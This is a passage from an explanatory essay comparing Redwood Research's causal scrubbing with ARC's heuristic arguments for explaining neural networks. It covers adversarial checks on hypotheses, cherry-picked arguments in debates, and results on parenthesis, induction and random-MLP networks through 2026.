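If each requirement holds with probability 1% and the chance of no repeats is 10%, the original method gives 0.01% and the corrected one gives 0.1%. Christiano and colleagues found that the correction typically made the estimate significantly better than using either requirement alone. In heuristic arguments, a bad estimate should prompt someone to find the missing relation, as it did here. But the researchers needed an independent sign that the estimate was bad, because they couldn't tell from the calculation itself.

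An estimate can also be accurate for the main quantity but badly wrong for a small one. In another example from the same paper, 15 frictionless balls start at random places on the left half of a pool table, each moving at one metre per second in a random direction. The problem is to estimate the probability that most of them are on the left after 20 seconds.

Tracking all the balls together is intractable, so Christiano and colleagues treat them as independent but keep the link between each ball's own position and velocity. This reduces the problem from 60 dimensions to four. The answer is extremely close to 50%, and the remaining bias towards the left shrinks exponentially with time.

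But the balls might all start out moving almost straight up and down the table, in separate lanes. Then they never collide, and they all stay on the left. The chance that a given ball is moving close enough to straight up and down is proportional to 1/t, where t is the elapsed time, so the chance for all 15 is proportional to 1/t¹⁵. This chance is tiny, but it shrinks more slowly than an exponential, so after a long enough time this case accounts for most of the remaining bias.

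The estimate misses this because it gives each pair of balls a new, independent chance to collide at every moment, but balls in separate lanes that haven't collided yet never will. The omission hardly affects the 50%, but an estimate of how far the probability is from 50% would eventually be wrong by an enormous factor.

### Correlations that resampling keeps

Causal scrubbing breaks correlations only between activations that come from different inputs. Suppose the program in the earlier example had taken a and b from the same random input. Their signs would have matched three quarters of the time, as in the original network, and the scrubbed loss would have been 3 without anyone needing to know about the correlation or explain it.

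Causal scrubbing also preserves correlations inside each component it resamples. If an attention head outputs 64 numbers, they form 2,016 pairs, each with its own covariance, and there are many more interactions among larger groups. Resampling the head replaces all 64 numbers together, which preserves these relations even if the explanation doesn't account for them. A heuristic argument, by contrast, has to derive each covariance it uses.

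The choice of which activations to draw together is therefore part of the hypothesis. In one of Redwood's examples, two unimportant activations, R and S, feed one node, and two more, X and Y, feed another. A researcher could draw all four from one input, draw each pair from its own input, or use four separate inputs. Redwood considers all three reasonable tests of slightly different hypotheses. A hypothesis that uses more inputs is more specific, because it permits more swaps and assumes that breaking more correlations is harmless.

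By default, causal scrubbing uses one shared input for all of a node's unimportant parents, which keeps R and S together but separate from X and Y. This also keeps the mixed inputs fairly realistic. Redwood wants these inputs to have some of the correlations found in the training data, but admits "we're not sure exactly which ones matter."

Under this compromise, whether scrubbing preserves an omitted correlation depends partly on where the activations enter the graph. In the earlier example, a and b enter different nodes, U and V, so the program draws them separately and the loss is 2. If the researcher redraws the network so that both errors enter the final sum directly, the program draws them together and the loss is 3. The same choice matters in the network with sin(x), sin(x) and −sin(x), where the hypothesis ignores two components. If the program draws them together, they cancel exactly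 and the scrubbed output is perfect. If it draws them separately, they add noise and the hypothesis may fail.

A hypothesis can therefore pass causal scrubbing partly because of unexplained correlations in the sampled runs, which a deductive estimate can't use.

### Estimates that no distribution could produce

A scrubbed expectation is an average of f over actual runs, even when the mixed inputs are strange. It therefore can't be negative if f is a square, and it must lie between 0 and 1 if f is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Sparse propagation doesn't guarantee this, because there may be no distribution with both the covariances it calculates and the zeros it fills in.

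Christiano and colleagues show this with three quantities, X, Y and Z, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The covariance of X and Y is 0.9, and so is that of Y and Z, but nobody has calculated the covariance of X and Z. Expanding a square gives

E[(X − 2Y + Z)²] = 6 − 4(0.9) − 4(0.9) + 2Cov(X, Z) = −1.2 + 2Cov(X, Z).

Setting the unknown covariance to zero gives an estimate of −1.2, which is impossible because a square can't have a negative average. Cov(X, Z) must be at least 0.6 for the average to be at least zero. X and Z both follow Y closely, so they must be related to each other.

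The maximum-entropy guess takes this into account:

Cov(X, Z) = Cov(X, Y) × Cov(Y, Z) / Var(Y) = 0.9 × 0.9 / 1 = 0.81.

The estimate is then −1.2 + 1.62 = 0.42. It treats X and Z as independent given Y, as causal scrubbing would. If the three quantities are jointly Gaussian and the program draws X and Z from two different inputs with the same value of Y, the covariance of X and Z is exactly 0.81. Setting it to zero ignores the known relationship between each of them and Y.

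Longer chains can make the error worse. Take five quantities with variance 1, where each has a covariance of 0.9 with the next, and estimate the variance of y₁ − y₂ + y₃ − y₄ + y₅. If the explanation lists only the covariances between neighbours and the rest are set to zero, the estimate is 5 − 8(0.9) = −2.2. The maximum-entropy guess for the missing covariances is 0.9² for quantities two steps apart, 0.9³ for three steps and so on, which brings the estimate to about 1.06. For a chain of 101 such quantities, using zeros would give −79.

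An impossible estimate at least shows that the list of covariances is inadequate. Causal scrubbing gives no such warning, because a scrubbed loss of 2 looks equally plausible whether the true loss is 1, 2 or 3. Sparse propagation can also be wrong without warning, as in the example with a and b, where its estimate of 2 was plausible but incorrect.

Christiano and colleagues reject the easy fix of replacing every negative estimate with zero. It throws away the information behind the estimate and puts the answer at the edge of what is possible, as if the missing terms happened to cancel the known ones exactly. A simple version also violates linearity, one of the properties they require of an estimator.

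For covariances, a method can do better by tracking every pair, or by finding the maximum-entropy distribution that fits the known values. Either takes time that grows with the square of the number of quantities. When the pairs with known covariances form a chain or a tree, finding the distribution takes time proportional to the number of quantities.

Higher cumulants are much harder. Suppose X has mean 0, variance 1 and a fourth cumulant of 100, its third and fifth cumulants are zero, and nobody has calculated the sixth. Setting the sixth to zero gives E[X⁴] = 103 and E[X⁶] = 1,515, so that

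E[(100X − X³)²] = 10,000 − 200(103) + 1,515 = −9,085.

The paper uses 100 for E[X⁴] and gets −8,485, which is just as impossible. Maximum entropy doesn't give a sensible replacement here. A distribution that is Gaussian almost all the time but very rarely takes an enormous value can have entropy arbitrarily close to a Gaussian's. As that value becomes rarer and larger, the sixth cumulant grows without limit, so no distribution attains the maximum.

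Causal scrubbing avoids this difficulty because it draws from a finite set of inputs, where a maximum-entropy distribution always exists and the program can sample from it without calculating any cumulants. For heuristic arguments, even when a maximum-entropy distribution exists, finding it may be impractical. Christiano and colleagues describe six quantities for which the joint distribution of every five is known but the interaction among all six is not. A maximum-entropy guess exists, but they know of no way to approximate it in polynomial time.

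## Can an adversary expose what an explanation has left out?

Causal scrubbing can give a false hypothesis a good score when the hypothesis's omissions happen to cancel, so it is less reliable than the proof checker Redwood Research wanted it to match. Redwood suspects that no efficient algorithm could reject every false explanation of a network, and that the problem is NP-hard. It therefore proposed a weaker check, an idea it credits largely to ARC. An adversary looks for details to add to the hypothesis. The hypothesis passes unless some addition changes the scrubbed score a lot, which would show that it had left out something that matters.

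### Joining two hypotheses

The check combines the researcher's hypothesis with the adversary's addition, using an operation Redwood calls a join. The join permits a swap only if both hypotheses permit it, so it preserves all the structure that either one preserves.

The earlier network adds the outputs of U and V, whose errors are a and b, and has a loss of 3. The researcher's hypothesis matches this loss only because two omissions cancel. Leaving out the correlation between the errors lowers the loss under the hypothesis by 1, and leaving out a useful component raises it by 1.

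Now suppose the inputs are photographs and lighting causes the errors. A quarter of the photographs are dark, which makes both errors +1, and another quarter are overexposed, which makes both −1. In the remaining half, each error is independently +1 or −1 at random. The signs still match on three quarters of the inputs.

The adversary adds that lighting matters at U and V. The table shows which photographs could supply U's activation for photograph 1, a dark one on which U should output 5.

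| Photograph | Correct output of U | Lighting | Researcher permits the swap | Adversary permits the swap | Join permits the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | Overexposed | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | 8 | Dark | No | Yes | No |
| 4 | 5 | Dark | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the join, the program still draws U and V from different photographs, but both photographs must have the same lighting as the reference photograph. The errors therefore always reinforce each other in dark and overexposed photographs, where they contribute a loss of 4. In the rest they are unrelated and contribute 2 on average. Overall the errors contribute 3, as they do in the real network. The missing component adds 1, so the scrubbed loss rises from 3 to 4, which shows that the hypothesis is incomplete. If the researcher then includes the missing component, the loss returns to 3.

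We can also describe this operation using the interpretation graphs. We first give both graphs the same shape, adding nodes that do nothing where necessary. Each node of the joined graph then holds a pair of values, one from each hypothesis. Here U's node would hold the correct output and the lighting, and two inputs match only if both values match.

According to Redwood, searching for such additions would deal with all of its counterexamples. In the guessing game about hashes, a false hypothesis raised the model's score from 0.25 to 2.625 because the program could replace HARD inputs with EASY ones. An adversary can fix this by adding that the mode, HARD or EASY, matters. HARD inputs then get their activations from other HARD inputs, where the model answers "I don't know" and scores 0. EASY inputs get theirs from EASY inputs with the same guess and average 0.5, so the overall score returns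 to 0.25.

The adversary can also ask the program to draw two activations from the same input. In the earlier interference example, this keeps the two halves of the error term together and raises the measured error from 2 back to 4. Redwood wants both sides to be able to make such requests, which is one reason to sample unimportant activations separately by default.

### Looking for the worst swaps

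A hypothesis permits many experiments, and ordinary causal scrubbing runs the one with the most swaps. One of the method's developers later recast the adversary's job as choosing the permitted set of swaps that makes the hypothesis look worst. The developer thought this was equivalent to joining the hypothesis with one that an adversary chooses. A critic of the original method agreed that this would probably catch cancelling errors, but replied that a maximum changes less smoothly than an average and may be a less informative measure of how wrong a hypothesis is.

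A harsher test lets the adversary choose the worst swap for each input. No join does this, because a join only narrows the group of inputs, and the program still draws from that group at random.

Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, ran a search closer to this harsher test. They took three published circuits, sets of components said to account for a language model's behaviour on a task, and replaced the activations outside each circuit with those from a second input. For a million input pairs per task, they measured the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the full model's, which is 0 when the two give the same probabilities and grows as they differ.

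For the GPT-2 circuit that predicts which name completes a sentence, the average divergence was 5.15 and the worst was 14.64. Many of the worst pairs involved a romantic object (a kiss or a necklace). Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that components outside the circuit may stay inactive until such an object appears. Another circuit predicts the next parameter in the description of a Python function. In seven of its ten worst pairs, the second input was the same function, which had a parameter called "file". This pushed the circuit towards predicting "file" even though the first input didn't contain it. A third circuit, which predicts a later year, did much better, and its top prediction matched the full model's even in the ten worst cases.

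The test was stricter than the one the circuits' original datasets imply. In the name task, for example, those datasets paired sentences that differed only in the names, while uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso also let the object and the place differ. Still, the romantic objects are the kind of clue an adversary should find. The search doesn't identify which component responds to necklaces, so someone still has to work that out and add it to the hypothesis.

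### When the graphs don't fit together

The join is well defined when both hypotheses use the same computational graph of the model. But researchers may rewrite the model as any graph that computes the same function, and the adversary needs the same freedom, so the two hypotheses may use incompatible graphs.

Suppose a network adds three numbers. The researcher writes the sum as (x + y) + z and makes a claim about the node x + y. The adversary writes it as x + (y + z) and makes a claim about y + z. The functions are identical, but the researcher's graph has no activation equal to y + z, so we can't say whether both hypotheses permit a swap there. Forbidding every swap would satisfy both claims, but the program would then run the original network and test nothing.

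Confining the adversary to the researcher's graph would avoid the problem but restrict the adversary too much. Important structure may be visible only after a rewrite that the researcher didn't choose, perhaps because it would have worsened the score. Redwood calls the lack of a general join "a pretty bad problem" and reports that ARC had worked on essentially the same problem for some time without solving it.

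ARC's work is relevant here because Christiano and colleagues want a heuristic estimator Ẽ, among other things, to be linear and to respect proofs. Together these properties imply that if X and Y are provably equal, some argument makes the estimates of X and Y agree, whatever other arguments accompany it. An estimator with both properties could take an argument about (x + y) + z, another about x + (y + z), and a proof that the sums are equal, and return a consistent estimate. Cumulant propagation can't be relied on to do this because it doesn't respect proofs. No later work seems to have supplied either a general join for causal scrubbing or an estimator that would make one unnecessary.

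### Adding arguments to a heuristic estimate

Combining arguments is easier in ARC's framework, at least on paper. A heuristic estimator takes a set of arguments, so an adversary simply adds to the set. ARC's goal for a well-supported estimate μ of a quantity X even has the same form as Redwood's check. There should be an argument π such that

Ẽ(X, π, π₁, …, πₙ) ≈ μ for every choice of π₁, …, πₙ,

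including choices meant to mislead. How close the estimates must be depends on the problem. In the SHA-256 example, an adversary can easily find arguments that shift the estimate by around 2⁻²⁵⁶, but a spurious argument should not be able to shift it by as much as 2⁻¹²⁸.

But as with the earlier sum of three terms, a valid argument can make an estimate worse, and an adversary can select arguments that do. Suppose X is a sum of 100 terms, 40 of them +1 and 60 of them −1, so X = −20. With no information about any term, the estimate is 0. If an adversary proves the values of only the 40 positive terms, the estimate becomes 40 and the error grows from 20 to 60. The problem gets worse as the number of terms grows. A sum of a million random ±1 terms is typically about 1,000 away from zero, but proving the values of all the positive terms would raise the estimate to about 500,000.

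Christiano and colleagues' principle of unpredictable errors doesn't remove this difficulty. In their square root example, the estimate starts at 90 and the true value is 78. Nine of the twenty digits are 5 or higher, and they add up to 60. Proving only those nine raises the estimate to 60 + 11 × 4.5 = 109.5. The estimator has no basis for predicting a rise before it receives the proof of any particular digit, but someone who has looked at all the digits can guarantee one by presenting only the high ones.

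To correct for this, an estimator would have to account for how its arguments were chosen. If someone chose an argument because it raised the estimate the most, the absence of a stronger one is evidence. Christiano and colleagues point out that a heuristic estimator, as they define it, can't use this evidence because it makes no assumptions about how the arguments were chosen.

### Why two debaters may not settle the matter

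It seems natural to give the other side a turn. One debater would look for arguments that raise the estimate, a second would look for arguments that lower it, and they would alternate. ARC has a counterexample to the hope that this always leads to the truth. Consider the infinite series

X = f(1)/1ˢ + f(2)/2ˢ + f(3)/3ˢ + …,

where s is between 1/2 and 1, and each f(x) is 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. The average of f(x) is 0, and the series almost surely has a finite total. But this depends on positive and negative terms offsetting each other. The positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms alone to minus infinity.

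Each argument calculates one term, and all arguments have the same length. The first debater reveals the terms where f(x) = 2, starting with the largest, and the second does the same for the terms where f(x) = −1. About one term in three is positive, so the first debater's kth term is near x = 3k. Two in three are negative, so the second debater's kth term is near x = 1.5k. Round k therefore changes the estimate by about

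2/(3k)ˢ − 1/(1.5k)ˢ = (2 − 2ˢ)/(3k)ˢ.

This is positive because s is less than 1. The second debater's terms come earlier in the series, where the divisors are smaller, but this doesn't make up for each f(x) being only half as large. The changes add up to infinity, so the estimate grows without limit even though both debaters make only true statements and have equal time. With s = 2/3, it is about 5.5 after 1,000 rounds and about 59 after a million. The true total has mean 0 and a standard deviation of 2.7.

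Christiano and colleagues show that similar trouble can arise even for a quantity that, unlike X, has upper and lower bounds. They construct one that provably lies between −1 and 1 by taking a series of the same kind, with f(x) equal to +1 or −1 and s = 2/3, and clipping its running total to that range. An adversary first reveals negative terms that add up to less than −100. The sum of the remaining terms has a standard deviation of about 1.9, so the estimator is nearly certain that the total will stay far below −1, and its estimate of the clipped value is close to −1. The adversary then reveals positive terms until the known ones add up to more than 100, and the estimate moves close to 1. Enough unrevealed terms always remain to reverse the estimate again. A variant of this construction can make a debate oscillate forever.

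ARC replies that the problem currently seems confined to "poorly behaved" quantities. The series above converge only because their terms cancel. If the absolute values of the terms had a finite sum, once someone had revealed the largest terms, no selection from the rest could move the estimate far. Some analogue of this condition might guarantee convergence more generally, but ARC doesn't know how to define it and is disappointed that a provable bound isn't enough. If a subtler form of cherry-picking worked on arbitrary quantities, ARC's goal of estimates that withstand misleading arguments would be impossible, which would call the whole project into question.

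The reply is plausible, but it relies on nobody having found a worse example so far. The problem also affects long finite sums with many cancelling terms, not only infinite series. The estimate for such a sum will eventually be right, but an adversary can keep it far from the truth until the estimator has seen a large fraction of the terms.

Christiano and colleagues also consider a weaker guarantee, which allows for misleading arguments by letting the reply cost more. For any true statement φ and any arguments π⁻ already presented, there should be a reply π⁺ such that

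|π⁺| − log Ẽ(φ, π⁻, π⁺) < |φ| + |π⁻| + δ,

where the vertical bars denote length and δ is a constant. An opponent who has presented longer arguments may thus require a longer answer. They doubt that this allowance fully handles cherry-picking.

### What this implies for Redwood's check

ARC's examples are about estimates, and neither group showed that they also apply to an adversarial check on causal scrubbing, as Redwood proposed. Causal scrubbing is safer in one respect, because its score can't oscillate forever. The dataset is finite, and each addition to a hypothesis on a fixed graph removes permitted swaps. If the adversary keeps adding to the hypothesis, eventually no swap can change anything, and the score equals that of the original network.

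However, the finite version of the problem seems to carry over. Suppose the labels in a dataset have a random error n and a network's predictions have a random error r. Each is +1 or −1, and all four combinations are equally common. The loss is (r − n)², which is 4 when the errors differ and 0 when they agree, so it averages 2. A researcher says that r is noise, and resampling r leaves the average loss at 2, as it should.

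An adversary can add a hypothesis that forbids any swap on the inputs where the loss is 4 but lets the other inputs exchange their values of r. The inputs with a loss of 4 keep that loss. Among the others, half of the swaps make the errors differ, so the average loss rises from 0 to 2, and the overall average becomes 3. If the adversary instead freezes the inputs where the loss is 0, the overall average falls to 1. The researcher's claim was right, yet a selective addition can raise or lower the score by half. The researcher can restore the score of 2 by freezing the remaining inputs too, but must then give up the claim that r is interchangeable noise.

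A large change in the score therefore shows that the addition preserved something the hypothesis had ignored, but it doesn't show that a good explanation needed to include it. The size of the addition ought to count as well. In the photograph example, the adversary moved the loss by 1 with a single feature that takes three values. Moving it by 1 in the noise example requires a separate yes-or-no fact about every input. Redwood has suggested a budget for how much a hypothesis may reduce the entropy of the scrubbed inputs, to reward specific explanations. Applying such a budget to the adversary might rule out the second kind of addition while allowing the first. The budget would need careful design, because in ARC's series the estimate goes to infinity even though the two debaters have equal budgets.

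## How well have the two standards worked on trained networks?

When Redwood published causal scrubbing in 2022, it used the method to test explanations of two small trained transformers, and neither explanation passed completely. ARC's clearest successes with heuristic arguments are on networks with random weights, and its researchers still struggle with trained networks that have only a few hundred parameters.

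### The parenthesis classifier

Redwood's first test case was the network that labels strings of up to 40 parentheses balanced or unbalanced. It is a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. A balanced string has as many opening as closing parentheses, and when we read it from right to left, the opening ones never outnumber the closing ones. Redwood had already studied the network by hand and thought it checked both conditions.

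Redwood Research split this explanation into three claims:

1. Only three attention heads matter for their direct effect on the output. Two carry the result of the equal-count check, together with whether the string starts with an opening parenthesis. The third carries the result of the right-to-left check.
2. The two equal-count heads depend only on their input at the first parenthesis.
3. The third head combines separate right-to-left checks from every position in the string.

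The researchers tested each hypothesis on 2,000 scrubbed inputs. They used only random strings, so the scores don't cover the deliberately tricky ones in the training data.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything matters (the original network) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Claim 1 | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| Claims 1 and 2 | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Claims 1 and 3 | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
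| All three claims | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Nothing matters (shuffled outputs) | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

The score falls as the claims become more detailed. Redwood concluded that the explanation was reasonably accurate but missed some paths or misidentified some features.

Under an earlier version of claim 1, which left out the opening parenthesis, the two heads carried only the equal-count result. That version recovered 88%, and Redwood admitted that this score alone wouldn't have shown that the claim needed fixing. The two features agree on most strings, so using the wrong one barely lowered the score.

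The baseline also inflates the percentages. About 26% of the strings are balanced. A predictor that gives every string a 26% probability of being balanced has a loss of 0.573, which would count as 87% recovered, compared with 72% for the full explanation.

A Redwood researcher later acknowledged that the results should have included this comparison, but still considered the score meaningful. The scrubbed network is very confident, so its mistakes add a lot to the loss, and the researcher expected that rescaling its outputs would bring the loss well below the constant predictor's. A critic replied that others shouldn't be expected to care about such numbers without extensive justification, including adversarial tests.

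The accuracy figures give the defence some support. The scrubbed network classifies 82% of strings correctly, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced". But that gain is less than a third of the gap between 74% and the original network's near-perfect accuracy, a modest result for a network this small.

### Induction in a two-layer language model

The second test case was an attention-only language model with two layers of eight heads each. It had learned induction, which means predicting B after A if "A B" appeared earlier in the text. For example, if "Mr. Dursley" appeared earlier, the model predicts "ley" after "Mrs. Durs".

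An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies a value from the positions where they match best. In the standard account of induction, a first-layer head copies each token (a word or piece of a word) to the position after it. A second-layer induction head then uses the current token as its query, looks for an earlier position whose key contains the same token, and copies the token at that position, which is the token that followed the current one last time.

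*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this account on two induction heads, using web texts that end in a token for which induction tends to help. The researchers split the heads' inputs into paths and gave the supposedly unimportant paths input from a different text.

On this scale, 0% is the loss of 0.213 measured when the induction heads receive an entirely different text, and 100% is the original loss of 0.160. The scores therefore measure only how much of the induction heads' contribution survives, and we can't compare them with the scores for the parenthesis classifier.

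| What the induction heads may use | Queries alone | Keys alone | Values alone | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| All first-layer heads, with attention patterns from another text | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| The same, with the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| The same, with four first-layer heads left unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
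| The last three tokens, with three first-layer heads simplified in the queries | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The first revision accounted for the many first-layer heads that attend partly to the current token and so change its representation in a predictable way. It let the induction heads use this change, but not any link between the attention patterns and the particular text.

The second revision let the queries and keys include the two preceding tokens. An induction head may respond more strongly when two tokens in a row match, as " D" and "urs" do in the Dursley example.

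The third revision dealt with first-layer heads that attend to every earlier copy of the current token. The positions of those copies differ between texts, so attention patterns from another text misrepresent these heads. The researchers left three of them unscrubbed, along with the head that copies the previous token. This raised the score to 91% but made the hypothesis less specific.

The last revision again made the hypothesis more specific. In the first layer, all copies of a token carry the same information, so attending to the copies has much the same effect as attending to the current token. When computing the queries, the researchers kept the output that the three heads would produce if they attended only to the current token, and resampled the difference between that output and the real one. The score was 86%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.167.

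Each revision made useful progress by identifying information that the standard account had left out. However, the hypotheses specify only which paths matter, not what the activations on those paths represent, so even the one that scored 86% doesn't fully explain the computation. The 35% score was not very surprising, since some of the people behind the standard account guessed it roughly right when the researchers described the experiment to them.

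### Why Redwood gave up on interpretability

A few months after Redwood Research published its post, Buck Shlegeris, one of causal scrubbing's developers, wrote in a comment on it that he had been wrong to think he understood the scores. He could say what the test measured, but he wrote "I don't really know what those numbers mean" about the resulting percentages.

He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95%. But the explanations scored lower, and he couldn't tell whether they were good enough for safety work or too incomplete to be useful. He proposed judging them by what people could do with them, such as constructing inputs that fool the model or distinguishing two mechanisms that produce the same answer. Researchers could still use the scrubbing score to search for explanations, much as developers train language models to predict text but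 judge them by their usefulness.

In a later review, Shlegeris wrote that the method's main contribution was negative results about interpretability. These included the induction experiments and "mediocre results" on the GPT-2 circuit that predicts which name completes a sentence. Partly because of these results, Redwood abandoned interpretability research within months, a decision he was glad of. He thought nobody had produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy models, and he didn't expect anyone to. He now recommends that researchers who work with model internals measure performance on practical tasks instead.

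Shlegeris also suggested that few others had taken up causal scrubbing because it is annoying to implement and makes explanations look bad, which gives researchers little incentive to use it. He thought the explanations look bad because they are unimpressive.

His two statements don't quite agree. If nobody knows what a score of 72% means, the score is weak evidence that an explanation has failed, and in the earlier comment he called himself agnostic. The case against the standard account of induction is stronger, because the revisions showed specific things that the account omits. That is good evidence against one account of one behaviour, but it is not good evidence that faithful explanations are unattainable in general.

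One researcher who replied to the review had used a hand-built version of causal scrubbing to check published explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic, and found that they held up quite well. Two others had used similar tests to confirm their solutions to interpretability puzzles set by Stephen Casper. The first researcher agreed that causal scrubbing was little used partly because it tended to return poor scores. These results on toy models don't contradict Shlegeris, whose claim was about larger networks, but they show that causal scrubbing can give a good explanation a good score.

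### Circuit tests in 2025 and 2026

Resampling has remained in use more than the full causal scrubbing algorithm. Many researchers now look for circuits automatically, by replacing activations and keeping the parts whose replacement hurts performance. One developer of an automated search method that builds on causal scrubbing sees the two as separate steps in a project, where the search goes over all of a model's components to suggest a hypothesis and causal scrubbing tests it.

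Researchers have since built a shared benchmark for comparing methods of this kind. Methods that estimate each part's contribution, or that learn which parts to switch off, do best at locating circuits. A supervised method does best at finding where a model represents a particular variable. Features from sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for breaking activations into interpretable pieces, do no better than individual neurons. Ranking first on the benchmark doesn't show that a method finds a complete explanation, and the adversarial search described earlier found large errors in two published circuits.

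Interpretability methods can also find explanations where there is nothing to explain. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) named *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* after a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics appeared to show a dead salmon responding to pictures of people. They argue that interpretability has the same problem, and that even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A convincing circuit is therefore weak evidence unless the same procedure fails to find an equally convincing one in an untrained network.

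*Concrete Methods for Heuristic Estimation on Neural Networks* proposes combining automated circuit discovery with causal scrubbing and surprise accounting. Under this scheme, each connection in a circuit would add to the explanation's surprise, and the scrubbed model's errors would count as the remaining surprise. A search could then no longer get the best score by keeping the whole network. The scrubbed score would still come from sampled runs, though, so the result wouldn't be a deductive estimate in ARC's sense. There seem to be no published results on how well the combination works on a trained network.

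### Estimates from weights against sampling

ARC has tested its methods mostly on random networks, where it can measure success precisely. It compares the methods with random sampling that uses the same number of arithmetic operations.

Wu and colleagues ran cumulant propagation on random ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide, with between 2 and 12 hidden layers. They varied K, the highest order of cumulant that the algorithm tracks, from 1 to 4. They took the average over about 17 billion sampled inputs as the true answer. At a width of 256, the results were:

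| Hidden layers | Best versions of the algorithm compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once K reaches 4 |

On a network with four hidden layers, the third-order version takes about as much compute as running the network on 5,700 inputs. If it had a 100-fold advantage, sampling would need about 570,000 inputs to match its error. A standard improvement to sampling, which spreads the inputs more evenly than chance would, was only 1 to 10 times better than ordinary sampling.

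The method works less well on deeper networks because each additional order of cumulant improves accuracy less. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the mean squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers and n is the width. At a width of 256, raising the order K by 1 multiplies the computation by about 256. Ignoring constants, this lowers the conjectured bound by a factor of 128 with two hidden layers, but only 32 with eight. Sampling always reduces the mean squared error by a factor of 256 for the same extra computation, so it catches up sooner on deeper networks.

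Sampling can also do better on narrow networks, where tracking higher orders sometimes makes the mechanistic estimate worse. It often runs faster too, which Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes to the lack of any serious attempt to optimise the code for hardware. That is reasonable for a research prototype, but for now the mechanistic method's advantage is in the number of operations rather than in running time.

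In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem to outsiders. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* sets the width at 256 and starts with eight hidden layers, but write-ups from the contest's first phase describe networks with 32. *A technique census of Phase 1*, an entrant's survey of the methods tried, calls approaches that propagate cumulants "closed as a competitor" at that depth.

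One first-phase entry ran the same carefully chosen inputs through every network. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) reports that its score on 50 public networks was 4.2 times better than the sampling reference after adjusting for compute, and that its raw error was about 2.7 times lower. This is a better way of sampling, but because the inputs don't change between networks, it doesn't draw on any structure in a particular network's weights. Cumulant methods also remain in the contest. By September 2026, another entrant was using ARC's third-order algorithm as the core of an estimator.

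### From random to trained networks

The results on random networks provide little evidence about trained networks, where specific higher-order interactions can matter much more. The algorithm has no way to identify which of these interactions to track.

Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. They followed the gradient of an error estimated entirely from the two networks' weights. This worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training on sampled inputs. They suggest that the estimates may have become less reliable as the smaller network moved away from its random starting point. They also cite Fischer and colleagues, who in 2022 used means and covariances to train small classifiers on tasks such as recognising handwritten digits.

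Trained networks that only perform a small algorithmic task have also proved hard to explain. In January 2026, the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) *AlgZoo* released a collection of recurrent networks and transformers with between 8 and 1,408 parameters. Some of the recurrent networks read a list of numbers and give the position of the second largest. ARC studied one of these with 432 parameters, the size of a network with 16 hidden neurons that reads ten numbers, and failed to fully understand it.

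In *AlgZoo*, ARC defines understanding a model as working out an estimate of its loss from its mechanism. Hilton (2026), in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, proposes the practical target of making such estimates at least as accurate as sampling with the same computational budget. He reports that this can be surprisingly difficult even for models with dozens to hundreds of parameters. ARC has also worked with trained transformers of one to four layers, but those experiments concerned rare outputs (Hilton 2025, *Low probability estimation*).

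The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) plan for larger networks resembles a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case. The estimator would receive advice about which interactions to track, and each training step would update this advice slightly. The advice might be a more structured probability distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. For example, a model might begin by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse) to its own weights. The estimator might then need a compact description of the function's output, which a description of the weights wouldn't provide.

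Real data is another obstacle, because nobody has a formula for the distribution of text that people send to a language model.

### Is ARC's programme feasible?

David Matolcsi worked at ARC as a theoretical researcher for a little over a year and ended up sceptical of its agenda. He explains why in a series of posts, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, which ARC recommends to readers who want to understand the objections.

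One of Matolcsi's objections in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is about where explanation should stop. A network may contain things that nobody can explain or should need to. For example, it might have learned the capital of France simply because the training data contained it. Matolcsi argues that once ARC accepts this, its goal becomes unclear, because it needs a way to decide which regularities to take as given and which to explain.

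Someone who had since returned to ARC replied that by 2026 ARC had much clearer answers to most of Matolcsi's questions. They conceded that he might not find the new answers more comforting, but said the answers were bolder and easier to falsify, so ARC would either succeed or fail faster.

The goal of matching sampling seems to help with this objection, because researchers no longer have to decide in advance which features of a network deserve an explanation. If an estimate that ignores some feature is as accurate as sampling with the same amount of compute, they can leave that feature unexplained. Estimates can also easily miss this goal, as the 432-parameter network shows.

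But the belief behind it, which the Alignment Research Center calls the matching sampling principle, is very ambitious. Wu and colleagues conjecture that an estimate based on mechanism can match any estimation procedure, provided the estimator also has access to the training history or whatever else selected the parameters. They point out that one could then estimate how often one chess program beats another by reasoning about the rules and the programs' strategies, without playing any games. No published work comes close to this so far.

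Another ARC researcher, speaking personally, argued that a formal framework for heuristic arguments that convincingly applied to neural networks would probably be useful for something, even if ARC's larger plan failed. Even on this view, ARC still has to show that the framework works on trained networks.

Dmitry Vaintrob moved in the opposite direction from Matolcsi. He had been a vocal critic of heuristic arguments, spent about three months at ARC, and later wrote *Steelmanning heuristic arguments*, which he calls a nuanced "I was wrong" post. Both had inside experience of the programme, so their opposite changes of view suggest that reasonable people can still disagree about the theoretical case. In *Returning to ARC*, the organisation's returning executive director calls the programme "an ambitious bet" and reports being excited about its chances.

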